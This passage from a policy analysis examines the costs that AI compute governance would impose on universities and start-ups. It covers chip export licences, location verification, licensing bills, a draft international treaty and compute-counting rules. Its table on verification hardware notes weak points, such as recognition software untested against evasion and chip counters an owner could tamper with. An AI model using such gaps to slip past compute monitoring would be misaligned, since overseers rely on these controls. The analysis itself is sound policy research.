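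The department's summary of the new rule lists no exemption for universities or small orders. A university in São Paulo or Singapore that wanted 32 H100s would therefore appear to need a licence, although the same order would have been less than 2% of its annual allowance under the diffusion rule. The new rule is stricter for small research buyers in these five countries than the one it replaced, but less strict in many others because the worldwide licence requirement no longer applies. It also restores earlier licence requirements for several groups of countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

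The checks on data centres are closer to Egan and Heim's approach, because they depend on whether the volume of computing is "significant". A Malaysian data centre that rents a few GPUs to a Chinese start-up may not reach that level, but it still has to identify its customers and pay for doing so.

### Delays and lost sales

Little public evidence shows how long universities wait for chip licences. The US-China Business Council surveyed its members in August 2026 about goods they wanted to sell in China, and many reported long delays. *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (Khalid, 2026) reports that 82% of the firms with delayed products said a Chinese or other non-American supplier was ready to take the order. The companies surveyed have a strong interest in faster approvals, and the survey does not separate AI chips from other goods.

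Buyers sometimes have to wait for chips even after a licence is approved. Records released by a House committee show that the department approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the entries were labelled "Approved, not shipped".

A licensing delay does less harm to a research group that can rent chips while it waits. Suppose a Brazilian university orders 32 H100s for $960,000 and waits 90 days for the licence. Renting 32 H100s for those 90 days would cost about $124,000, or 13% of the purchase price. If the university can't afford to rent, a three-year project loses about 8% of its time on the machine. By comparison, the exporter's staff might need only a few days to prepare the application.

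Nvidia has reported much larger figures for the loss of the Chinese market. In April 2025 the US government began requiring licences for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to meet earlier limits on sales to China. Nvidia recorded a $4.5 billion charge that quarter for unsold stock and purchase commitments, and said it could not ship another $2.5 billion worth of H20s.

Nvidia's losses come from blocked sales, so they are a poor guide to the cost of filling in forms or checking customers. The government could require a lot of paperwork or very little, regardless of how many applications it approves. Counting these losses as monitoring costs would make monitoring look thousands of times more expensive than the official estimates suggest.

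### Checking where chips are

A licence is of limited use if the buyer can secretly move the chips to another country. The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify the location of advanced chips after export. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three options: inspecting buildings, having companies attest to the location, or having the chips send signals that reveal it. The bill concerns a chip's location, and using a device to verify what the chip is computing would be a separate, harder task.

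The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm his account. Foster wants the bill to pass, but his account is plausible, because a company can oppose a requirement it knows how to meet.

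The method would largely determine who paid. For illustration, suppose that Nvidia spends $50 million developing a signalling system and sells a million chips that use it. That is $50 per chip, or about 0.2% of a $30,000 price, so a university buying 32 chips would pay at most $1,600 more for them. Inspections cost about the same for a small site as for a medium-sized one. If a visit costs $5,000, it adds $156 per chip for the university but only $1 per chip for a data centre with 5,000. Attestations need no equipment, but someone at the university would have to keep an inventory and sign the forms.

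Location signals from chips would probably suit universities best, provided the system is reliable. If a faulty signal made it look as if a chip had moved, the university might have to prove that it hadn't, which would be harder for a small computing team than for a cloud company.

Congress was close to passing the bill in early December 2026. On 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). By 8 December the House's defence bill included all three (AIAIAI.FYI, *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts*, 2026). One of the others, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, so exporters could not supply them to a Chinese university at any price.

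### Foreign students and joint projects

The 2024 cloud proposal would have treated foreign students differently depending on where they were. Executive Order 13984 counts anyone located in the United States as a US person, so a Chinese or Indian doctoral student at an American university would not have needed verification. The same student might have needed it to open a new account while home for the summer. A research partner at a foreign university would also have needed it.

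Universities could also have counted as providers under that proposal, which defined a provider as any US person offering a service on which others can run their own software, even for free. Read literally, this could include an American university that gives outside researchers accounts on its cluster. BIS probably did not intend this, since it left universities out of its count of affected providers. But a university with users abroad would have wanted a clear answer on whether it was covered, and might have found closing those accounts cheaper than writing an identification programme.

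Export rules can apply on a campus even if no equipment leaves it. Under US law, giving a foreign national controlled technology or source code in the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. A university may therefore need a licence before a foreign student joins a project.

For most AI research this should not be a problem. Running a program on an H100 does not teach the user how to design or manufacture one, which is the knowledge that the chip technology controls mainly restrict. The export regulations also exclude published information and most fundamental research whose results the researchers intend to publish. The risk is greater for a laboratory that designs chips with a company, or that receives confidential technical details under a contract restricting publication. A lawyer or export control officer needs to review these projects, and some need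 a licence.

The diffusion rule would have added a control on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. An American laboratory could have needed a licence to share such a model with a partner abroad. Academic groups that publish their weights would not have needed one. The control was dropped with the rest of the rule.

The rules are harder to apply to international campuses. The rule on organisations with Chinese headquarters could plausibly cover a Chinese university's branch in another country, even if most of its students were local. An American university's campus in Singapore might be exempt because its headquarters are in the US, while a Singaporean university would need a licence for the same chips. If the two shared a cluster, they would have to decide which of them was the buyer.

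Customer checks could also discourage legal collaborations. Egan and Heim list possible warning signs, including senior managers with current ties to research institutions in a country of concern and large flows of data to or from such a country. Both are normal in international science. Their scheme would apply these signs only to customers above the compute threshold, which excludes nearly all academics. If a cloud company applied them to everyone, a researcher with Chinese co-authors could face questions that other customers would not.

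### How much of the cost customers would pay

The BIS analysis estimates costs to cloud companies but not how much of those costs they would pass on to customers. The cloud rule never took effect, so nobody could have measured its effect on prices, and the November 2026 export rule is too recent for its effect to show clearly. Economic theory gives some idea of what to expect.

When a rule adds the same cost to every unit that competing suppliers sell, the share that customers pay is approximately

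pass-through = S ÷ (S + D)

S is the percentage by which suppliers increase what they offer when the price rises by 1%, and D is the percentage by which customers reduce what they buy. If S is 4 and D is 1, customers pay 80% of the cost. If chips are scarce and S is only 0.25, they pay 20%, because the price already reflects what customers are willing to pay. The share customers pay might therefore be low during a chip shortage and rise as suppliers build more data centres.

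Nvidia's position is different because it has few competitors. In the simplest textbook case, a single seller facing a straight-line demand curve passes on to buyers half of any increase in its cost per chip. The share Nvidia passes on could be higher or lower, depending on how buyers respond to price.

Fixed costs give a cloud company no immediate reason to change its hourly price, because they stay the same however many GPU hours it sells. An example is the $48,000 a year a company might spend on updating and certifying its programme. By BIS's upper estimate, fixed costs make up about half of the total. Over time, they could still raise prices by driving small providers out of the market.

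The checks would raise large cloud companies' prices very little. Amazon's cloud business had revenue of about $91 billion in 2023. Even if its customers alone paid the entire $171.7 million, their bills would rise by less than 0.2%, or about $240 for a run of 10^23 operations. At $500 per check instead of $39, the 1.8 million checks would cost about $900 million, or about 1% of that revenue.

A small provider would find it harder to pass on the cost. BIS's upper estimate averages about $93,000 per company, so a provider with annual revenue of $1 million would need to raise its prices by 9% to recover it. Its customers could switch to Amazon, whose prices would hardly change. The small provider would probably have to absorb most of the cost or stop serving foreign customers, and researchers who use it because it is cheap would lose that option.

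Most of the academics whom Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed had no cloud budget, so chip prices matter more to them than cloud prices. If location checks and licences raised the price of GPUs by 1%, Harvard's proposed $25 million purchase would cost $250,000 more, or Harvard would have to buy about eight fewer H100s.

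## Proposals with low limits: training licences and an international agreement

The measures discussed so far would require little of a university laboratory with 32 H100s, apart from the checks on buying chips and the EU's rules for general-purpose models. Two proposals from American non-profits would change that. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 model bill puts duties on training runs of 10^24 operations or more. A draft international agreement by researchers at MIRI starts at 10^22 operations, and at clusters of more than 16 H100s. Both would make some developers get permission before training, so those developers would face delays and possible refusal as well as paperwork.

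### The case for licences

Markus Anderljung and colleagues set out the usual case for licensing in a 2023 paper on frontier AI regulation. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, that developers cannot reliably prevent misuse after release, and that a model's abilities spread quickly once other people have copies. If they are right, penalties after the fact come too late, and a regulator needs the power to stop a model earlier. They presented licences as one option among several.

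In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a framework for a federal law under which an independent body would license companies that develop advanced general-purpose models, such as GPT-4. The framework set no compute threshold, so a university could not have told from it whether it needed a licence.

### Do licences protect incumbents?

The main economic objection is that licences favour the companies that already lead the market. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic can absorb the cost of pre-release approval much more easily than start-ups. It adds that economists were less surprised than most when OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing scheme in 2023.

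This objection is stronger when the threshold is lower, because an application costs about the same whatever the size of the run. At the 2024 rental price, a $200,000 application would add 16% to the computing bill for a run of 10^24 operations but only 0.16% at 10^26. A licence requirement that starts at 10^24 could therefore deter a start-up that can pay for the computing, while one that starts at 10^26 hardly would.

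*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) examines whether governments could run such a scheme. Stanford HAI's policy brief on the article, *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, explains that licensing needs a dedicated agency, clear eligibility criteria and standards for testing models before release. Setting these up would take months or years. If licences became mandatory before the standards existed, applicants would have to wait or guess what the agency wanted.

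The brief also warns that licences could burden organisations with fewer resources, impede useful safety research and leave the market to a few rich companies. These are predictions, since the United States has never licensed AI training. Many of the same concerns apply to registration, disclosure and audits, so they do not by themselves show that licences are the worst choice. However, only a licence makes the developer wait for a slow agency.

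Legislators know about the objection that such requirements could keep new companies out. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) would have created an AI Safety Review Office, and it declared that the office's requirements should not have this effect. A start-up could cite that declaration in a dispute, but the declaration would not make an application cheaper.

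### The Center for AI Policy's model bill

The Center wrote its *Model Legislation* (2024) for congressional offices to borrow from. The blogger thezvi, in *RTFB*, went through the bill section by section. A new federal agency would sort AI systems into tiers:

| Tier | Initial test | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low concern | Less than 10^24 operations in the final training run | None |
| Medium concern | At least 10^24 operations, and no higher tier applies | Register the training plan, then test the model every month |
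| High concern | A capability that could pose a major security risk, or capabilities at or near the frontier | Obtain permits |

A further category of extremely dangerous systems would need more safeguards.

Few academic projects would reach the medium tier, but some could. The larger Apertus model, at about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, would have been well inside it, and the smaller one just below it. The whole Kempner cluster could reach the threshold in 26 days. A developer in this tier would have to tell the agency who was training the model, where, for what purpose and with how much compute.

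The monthly tests would burden groups with slow machines the most. Isambard-AI could finish a run of 10^24 operations in five days, before the first monthly test. The laboratory with 32 H100s would need two and a half years and about 30 tests for the same run. If each test took one researcher two days, the tests would take 60 working days in total.

A developer whose model scored 80% on any of certain benchmarks would have to stop training and report it, because the model would then be of high concern. A 30-day wait would cost a start-up renting about 1,000 H100s more than the $1.25 million price of computing 10^24 operations. A university could give its chips to other users during the wait, so it would mainly lose the researchers' time.

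High-concern systems would need separate permits for the hardware, the training, possession of the weights and deployment. A developer would have to reapply after a substantial change to the hardware, the model or its user base. The agency could also require outside audits, attempts to break into the system, and liability insurance.

The agency would score each application, partly on the applicant's resources, abilities and reputation, rather than grant a permit to everyone who meets a fixed list of requirements. thezvi, who supports much of the bill's purpose, worries that this could lock out newcomers. Scoring on reputation protects incumbents more directly than the cost of the paperwork does, because a new company has no reputation and cannot buy one.

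The bill includes a fast-track form of less than two pages for specialised systems, such as those for weather forecasting, self-driving cars, fraud detection and image generation. This would spare many scientific projects a full application. The Center for AI Policy's *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* answers a critic by pointing out that the bill exempts harmless systems such as weather models. According to thezvi, someone would still have to fill in the form, though two pages is a small burden. The form would not help researchers building a general language model for linguistics.

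The bill sets no amount for application fees. It provides exemptions for research, fast-track applications and open-source projects, and some support for small businesses. The fee would probably be a minor cost. A university excused from paying it would still have to write the safety plans and buy any insurance or audit the agency required.

Some critics objected to the whole idea. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". Prior restraint means stopping people from publishing something before a court has found it unlawful. thezvi thought Cato makes such complaints too readily to be a useful guide.

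A year later the Center proposed a much narrower successor bill, which exempts developers who spend less than $1 billion on training (Center for AI Policy, 2025). At 2024 prices, that is 800 times the computing cost of a training run at the first bill's threshold. The successor keeps the deployment permits and adds independent auditors, but every university and most start-ups would be exempt.

### An international ban above 10^24 operations

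Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose the strictest limits in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and think it would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with current methods. Their draft agreement, led by the United States and China, would halt progress towards it, perhaps for decades. They acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist and call their numbers best guesses.

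| Training compute | Rule in the draft | Cost of the computing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 10^22 | No approval or monitoring | Up to $12,500 |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Approval before training, then monitoring | $12,500 to $1.25 million |
| Above 10^23, if further training an existing model | Ban | Above $125,000 |
| Above 10^24 | Ban | Above $1.25 million |

The draft does not include these costs, which are calculated from the same 2024 rental price as before. An "existing model" is one created before the agreement took effect.

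Training the larger Apertus model used about six times the compute that the ban would allow, which is 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed that limit by mid-2025. People could keep using these models, but could adapt them with no more than 10^23 FLOP.

The monitored band matters more to universities because its lower limit is low enough for them to reach. An introductory award of 10,000 GPU hours on Britain's public machines could pass 10^22 operations if a group spent it all on one model. The definition of a training run also includes large-scale searches for the best training settings, so an academic group's many small experiments might count as one run.

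To train in this band, a group would have to give the coalition's technical body an estimate of the operations and access to all its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors on site would both have to approve the training in writing. Either could refuse or ask for changes, and the draft sets no deadline for their decision. If the review took two inspectors five days at $1,000 a day each, it would cost $10,000, nearly as much as the computing for the smallest covered run. The coalition's member governments would pay for its regular budget, but researchers would have to wait for approval.

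Code and data could stay at the training site, inspectors could not take copies away, and the technical body would log who looked at what. These protections matter to a start-up whose main asset is its training method, and to a hospital laboratory with patient records. Neither could withhold the material entirely, because the body could block the training run if it did not get enough access.

Covered runs could use only techniques on an approved list. This would be a particular problem for computer scientists, who often try new techniques. They could test a new method below 10^22 operations, if the separate limits on research allowed it, but could not scale it up until the coalition added it to the list.

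The draft has no general academic exemption. The technical body could authorise exceptions, including for runs above 10^24, for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities it considered safe. A laboratory training a protein model might therefore get permission easily, but it would have to ask for an exception or find that one already existed, which it would not have to do under the EU rules.

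### Clusters of more than 16 H100s

Besides being registered, the chips in these clusters would have to be in facilities that governments had declared and inspectors could monitor. Each government would update its register of chips, including serial numbers where available, every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and approval. A broken chip would count as working until officials had certified its destruction.

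The limit also covers some laboratories whose chips have less combined speed than 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues measure speed in H100-equivalents, but they also limit total memory to that of 16 H100s, or 1,280 gigabytes. An A100 has less than a third of an H100's speed, but one version has the same 80 gigabytes of memory. Seventeen of those A100s would exceed the memory limit while matching only about five H100s in speed.

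Chips in the same place also count together. One of the draft's examples of a covered cluster is three servers with eight H100s each in one building. If three professors in the same department each owned one of those servers, none would have a covered cluster alone, but the department would.

The table applies the draft to machines described earlier, at the chip speeds used there.

| Machine | Time to 10^22 | What would happen to the chips |
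| --- | --- | --- |
| College desktop with four RTX 3090s | 2.8 years | Stay |
| Research group with 8 H100s | 5 weeks | Stay, unless other chips in the building take the total above the limit |
| Laboratory with 32 H100s | 9 days | Move to a monitored facility |
| Kempner cluster | 6 hours | Probably move, unless its present site becomes a monitored facility |
| Isambard-AI | Just over an hour | Unclear, but under monitoring |

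The plan would relocate clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents to a manageable number of secure sites and convert data centres above 10,000 in place. Kempner, one of the best academic clusters in the world, would be moved, because its peak speed without sparsity equals about 910 H100s, just under the limit. The plan does not specify what happens to clusters between 1,000 and 10,000, such as Isambard-AI.

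Most of the academics whom Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed work far below 10^22 operations and would never need approval for a training run. But they depend on university clusters, so the move would interrupt their work too.

Owners would keep their chips but use them remotely. Scher and colleagues do not consider this overly onerous because cloud customers already work this way. For illustration, if the laboratory's four servers drew 40 kilowatts and a data centre charged $200 a month per kilowatt, hosting would cost $96,000 a year, a tenth of the chips' purchase price. The university would offset some of this by spending less on its own power and cooling.

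The timetable is inconsistent. The agreement's main text gives governments 120 days to find and consolidate every covered cluster, but an appendix allows two years for clusters of 16 to 100 H100s. Under the appendix, the laboratory would have to report its chips at once but might keep them on campus for much longer.

A small company that rents chips would not have to move any, because the cloud provider would deal with the facility. The company could keep selling products built on existing models. To spend more than about $12,500 on training its own model, it would need the same approval as a university.

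### Research that would stop at any scale

Some limits in the draft do not depend on how much compute is used. Governments would restrict research that significantly improves the training of general-purpose AI or greatly reduces the compute it needs. They would also restrict methods for spreading training across unmonitored sites, and the design of better AI chips. Officials would classify each restricted activity as controlled or prohibited. Researchers could continue controlled activities under monitoring, but nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited research.

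A professor with one desktop computer could therefore have to abandon a research programme. The restriction might even apply to work like Khandelwal and colleagues' experiments in speeding up training on academic hardware. Research on specific uses, such as drug discovery, climate modelling and medical diagnosis, could continue as long as it did not advance general abilities.

Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea", but they prefer stopping a narrow field of research to monitoring home computers. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. To keep the same control over what people could build, governments would have to lower the limit of 16 H100s to about five after one year and to less than one after three, and would end up monitoring home computers.

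### How ready is the verification hardware?

Inspectors would be less intrusive if they could verify remotely what chips were doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms for monitoring or controlling chips on a scale from deployable now to speculative. The mechanisms most needed for an international treaty are among the least developed.

| Mechanism | Readiness | Known cost or limitation |
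| --- | --- | --- |
| Inspection of data centres | Deployable now | Takes a lot of labour and gives no continuous view |
| Software that recognises AI training | Deployable now with cooperative cloud companies | 95% accurate in tests, but nobody has systematically tested it against evasion |
| Power monitoring | Deployable now for rough detection | Cannot tell AI training from other heavy computing |
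| Location checks by signal delay | Near-term | Less than $1 million over several years for a network of servers |
| Counting operations on the chip | Needs research | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then 4 more to deploy widely |
| Cryptographic proof of how a model was trained | Needs research | Protocols still at an early stage |

False alarms matter particularly to universities, because their clusters also run climate models and molecular simulations. If the recognition software mislabelled 5% of jobs on a cluster running 1,000 a day, someone would have to sort out 50 wrong labels a day. Ansari found no published error rates for detection by power use.

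Counters on the chip might be cheap once they had been developed. One design puts 10,000 small security circuits on each chip, each with about 40,000 transistors, which would add up to 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. If the price rose in proportion, a $30,000 chip would cost $150 more, not counting the cost of designing the circuits. Ansari thinks the circuits would need to be bigger to resist physical attacks. H100s already have counters for operations, but these are meant for finding faults, and an owner determined to cheat could tamper with them.

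Many H100s can also run a protected program that proves to an outsider what it has done, but this does not yet work across several chips, so it can't be used for large training runs, which need hundreds or thousands of them.

Development and deployment would together take five and a half to eight years, but the agreement would start monitoring on its first day. Scher and colleagues think upgrading chips that governments are already tracking might take only one to two years. Until then, they rely on inspectors, cameras and limits on how fast chips can exchange data. If these measures didn't give enough assurance, the chips would have to be switched off. Slower links would make secret training harder but would also slow permitted scientific simulations that run on many chips together.

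### The reply to the cost objection, and compensation

Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets, deprive people of useful AI and risk leaks of sensitive information. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify these harms, since governments impose strict safety rules for risks hundreds of times less likely. They regard their plan as a compromise because it lets existing models keep running, whereas governments could instead destroy the chips.

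They suggest that governments could compensate owners by buying chips outright, paying a reduced price for broken ones, or subsidising electricity for those who moved their machines. In the United States, the Constitution would require appropriate payment if the government took private property. They also cite a programme that paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work, as a precedent for helping researchers who lose their jobs.

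None of this is a costed scheme, and it mostly covers hardware. A doctoral student whose topic became illegal, or a start-up whose investors had paid for a model it could no longer train, would have no clear claim under the draft.

The agreement would also protect incumbents in a way that a licence does not. Companies that trained large models before it took effect could keep selling access to them, while a new company could not legally train a rival model using more than 10^24 operations. However, the incumbents would lose their next models, which may be worth more to them than this protection.

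### What each side has to assume

AEI and the MIRI researchers both doubt that anyone can certify an advanced model as safe. AEI concludes that government approval would give at most a false sense of security and is not worth its cost, whereas Scher and colleagues at MIRI conclude that nobody should train such models until the science improves. They disagree about how bad the worst outcome could be and how likely it is.

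If the extinction risk is 10% and the agreement would remove even a tenth of it, the expected benefit is about 80 million lives. The cost of moving university clusters could not plausibly outweigh that. The calculation fails if the risk is far smaller, if a secret project could evade the agreement, or if a cheaper measure would work as well. It also assumes that models already in use cannot speed up AI research much. Scher and colleagues believed this in August 2025 but warned that, once it changed, inspectors would have to monitor how models are run as well as how they are trained. By late 2026 AI was doing a growing share of the research at leading laboratories, so the agreement might now need to be more intrusive than the draft.

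The incumbent argument holds only if approval costs about the same for everyone and the threshold is low enough to catch new companies. Both assumptions are reasonable for the Center's first bill, but the threshold in its successor is too high to catch new companies.

Someone could also accept the case for an agreement but object to the limit of 16 chips. At the optimistic speeds in the draft, 16 H100s would need two years to reach the banned level, and 100 would need about four months. A limit of 100 would therefore give a cheat a real opportunity, particularly one with several hidden clusters. But the appendix already allows governments up to two years to find every cluster of that size. A university that declared its 32 chips and let inspectors visit would be a much smaller risk than an owner who hid them, and letting it keep the chips on campus would save it the cost of moving them.

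## How compute is counted and how thresholds are kept up to date

The MIRI researchers' limit of 16 chips would have to fall to less than one chip within three years to keep up with better algorithms. Better algorithms also make the higher thresholds in laws outdated, though more slowly. Cheaper hardware lets more organisations cross a fixed threshold, so one that no university reaches in 2026 may cover some of them by 2036.

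If the price of computing halves every two years, a run of 10^26 operations, which costs about $125 million at the 2024 rental price, would cost $31 million after four years and $4 million after ten. At the ten-year price, Harvard's proposed GPU budget would pay for six such runs.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research estimating that better methods for language models have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, three years of progress would cut the number of operations needed for a given ability to a sixteenth. A model that needs 10^26 operations now would need about 6 × 10^24, roughly what the larger Apertus model used. A fixed threshold would therefore apply to more organisations each year while missing more of the models it was meant to cover.

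### How many models will cross the lines

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models will pass each threshold. They projected the total computing power used for AI, which grows about fourfold a year in their median case, and assumed that 30% to 40% of it goes into training released models. They divided that share among models of different sizes as companies did from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% ranges in brackets.

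| By the end of | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^27 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

The actual counts for 2020 to 2023 fall within the method's ranges. This is a fairly weak test, because Kumar and Manning fitted the method to data that included those years.

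Epoch AI, whose database the forecast used, had identified 33 models trained with more than 10^25 operations by mid-2025 and could not rule out another 22. The count of 33 is about halfway between the forecast's 23 for the end of 2024 and 45 for the end of 2025, so the forecast was on track. But many companies do not publish their training compute, so Epoch infers some of it from benchmark scores. These estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

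Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects that about 30 notable models will exceed the higher threshold by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its cautious and aggressive scenarios for 2027 give 10 and 80. Its median for 2027 is close to Kumar and Manning's 24, partly because both come from the same database.

The largest training runs have since grown more slowly than the trend. OpenAI's GPT-5 used less compute in pretraining, the long first stage of training on general data, than the model before it. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes this to a shortage of chips and to gains that take less compute in later stages of training. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, a 2025 model trained with about 5 × 10^26 operations, as the largest known run. Companies may have trained larger models without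 publishing the figures, but the number of models above 10^26 operations could also be growing more slowly than either forecast suggests.

Twelve organisations, none of them a university, made the 33 models on Epoch's list. They include OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, along with newer entrants such as xAI, the French company Mistral, the start-up Inflection, three Chinese companies (ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu) and the Saudi oil company Aramco. If the ratio of models to developers stayed the same, the 165 models forecast for 2028 would come from about 60 organisations, some of them much smaller than the first twelve.

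The forecasts are less informative about the lower thresholds that academics can reach, because the database over-represents well-known models. By May 2025, at least 324 models had probably passed 10^23 operations, but Epoch AI classed only 156 of them as notable.

### What goes into the count

The formula for training compute takes minutes to apply, but it covers only one training run, and developing a model takes many. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining. They argue that research linking compute to performance covers only this stage, and that fine-tuning usually adds about 1%. That was reasonable in 2024, but companies have since put far more compute into reinforcement learning, which trains the pretrained model further by rewarding good answers. Transformer reports that the cost of these later stages is becoming comparable to that of pretraining.

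The EU's count of training compute includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training text written by another model). Synthetic data can account for most of the total in an academic project. At two operations per parameter for each token, producing a trillion tokens with a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 1.4 × 10^23 operations, so a group that did this would pass 10^23 before it started training.

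Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose seven rules for a common standard:

1. Count all the compute and technical costs that went into the final system, including abandoned branches and data preparation.
2. Leave out what others spent on open resources that the developer obtained free.
3. Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society.
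4. Accept reasonable estimates.
5. Require an itemised report that an auditor can check.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which triggers the duties.
7. Update the thresholds and the counting rules regularly.

The broad count is mainly meant to deal with distilled models, which seem to have needed little compute if the count leaves out the larger model they learned from. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted $6 million budget left out the cost of training a stronger model that helped teach it. They criticise the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, for guidance that permits this omission.

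The choice of rules can decide whether a university is covered. The table applies two methods to an invented project.

| Work | Operations | Final pretraining run only | Casper and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final pretraining run | 6 × 10^22 | Counted | Counted |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 5 × 10^21 | Left out | Counted |
| Abandoned runs | 2 × 10^22 | Left out | Counted |
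| Synthetic data | 1.5 × 10^22 | Left out | Counted |
| Partner's training of a teacher model | 2 × 10^22 | Left out | Counted |
| Safety tests | 3 × 10^21 | Left out | Left out |
| Earlier training of a downloaded open model | 3.8 × 10^25 | Left out | Left out |
| **Total** | | **6 × 10^22** | **1.2 × 10^23** |

A threshold of 10^23 covers the project under only one of the two methods. The exemption for open resources matters most to academics. Without it, anyone who built on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the model in the table's last line, would start with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, already over the EU's higher threshold.

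The sixth rule is less favorable to them. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered a model only if it exceeded both a compute threshold and a cost threshold. If exceeding either one were enough, a hospital laboratory that bought expensive expert-written data could be covered even though it used little compute.

The principles count partners in a formal collaboration as one developer, so that companies cannot split a project to stay below a threshold. Three universities training a model together would have to add up their operations, including failed runs that a doctoral student may never have recorded. If an engineer took two weeks to assemble an itemised report, at the $91 an hour used in the California privacy assessment, the report would cost about $7,300, or 6% of the computing bill for a run of 10^23 operations. Casper and colleagues acknowledge the burden and the risk of sending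 sensitive details to a regulator.

Groups far below a threshold could avoid most of this work by calculating the most compute their hardware could perform. Four A100s running at full rated speed for a year could perform at most 3.9 × 10^22 operations, so a group with no other machines could show that a one-year project stayed below 10^23 without recording any experiments. The same calculation for the whole Kempner cluster gives 2.8 × 10^25, well below 10^26. If a regulator accepted these upper limits, nearly every university would avoid an itemised count under the American thresholds.

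### Counting fine-tuning above 15%

Hugging Face hosts more than a million models, and by the end of 2024 over 80,000 of them were modified versions of Llama. Requiring a compute report for each model would overwhelm both the regulator and the people who made the models. But if a law ignored fine-tuning, a developer could stop training just below the threshold and call the rest of the training fine-tuning.

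Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, suggest counting fine-tuning only when it adds up to more than 15% of the original training compute. They looked for the smallest increase in compute that reliably improves a model. In published experiments on language models, the error in a model's predictions varied by about 1% by chance, so they required an improvement of 2%. The same experiments imply that the extra compute this takes is

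0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

or 14.4% more, which they rounded up.

Suppose a model took 9 × 10^25 operations to train, just under a threshold of 10^26. If its developer fine-tunes it with 1.3 × 10^25 operations, or 14.4% of the original amount, the law does not count them. The model's legal total stays at 9 × 10^25, although the actual total is 1.03 × 10^26. If the developer instead uses 1.4 × 10^25 operations, or 15.6%, they all count, which brings the legal total to 1.04 × 10^26 and makes the law apply.

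At this scale the proposal would not affect researchers, because 15% of a run of 10^26 operations costs nearly $19 million. It would be much stricter at a low threshold. For a model trained with 9 × 10^22 operations, the limit would be 1.35 × 10^22, which costs about $17,000 and takes eight H100s seven weeks. The EU's one-third rule allows more than twice as much compute.

The 15% figure measures general improvement, and a model can gain a particular skill with far less compute. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the original compute. The limit is therefore better at catching disguised retraining than dangerous fine-tuning.

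Their other suggestions would cost academics more. They would have regulators multiply the training compute of a distilled model, one that has learned from another model, by up to ten, so a model trained with 2 × 10^22 operations might count as 2 × 10^23. They would also have regulators consider the compute used when a model runs, since more compute at that stage can replace some training. A university that publishes a model for download cannot know how much compute its users will run it with.

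### Compute, capability or company size

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept that compute is a crude measure of danger. Heim and Koessler would use it to decide which models to examine more closely, and then use tests of those models to choose safeguards. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, and a cloud company can check the figure against its billing records.

The case for measuring capability rests on dangerous models that need little compute. MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, proposed tens of thousands of toxic molecules in under six hours after researchers set it to look for them. Any compute threshold high enough to exempt ordinary research would miss such a tool. The Center for Data Innovation, the part of ITIF that commented on the Commerce rule, wanted performance-based thresholds for all models.

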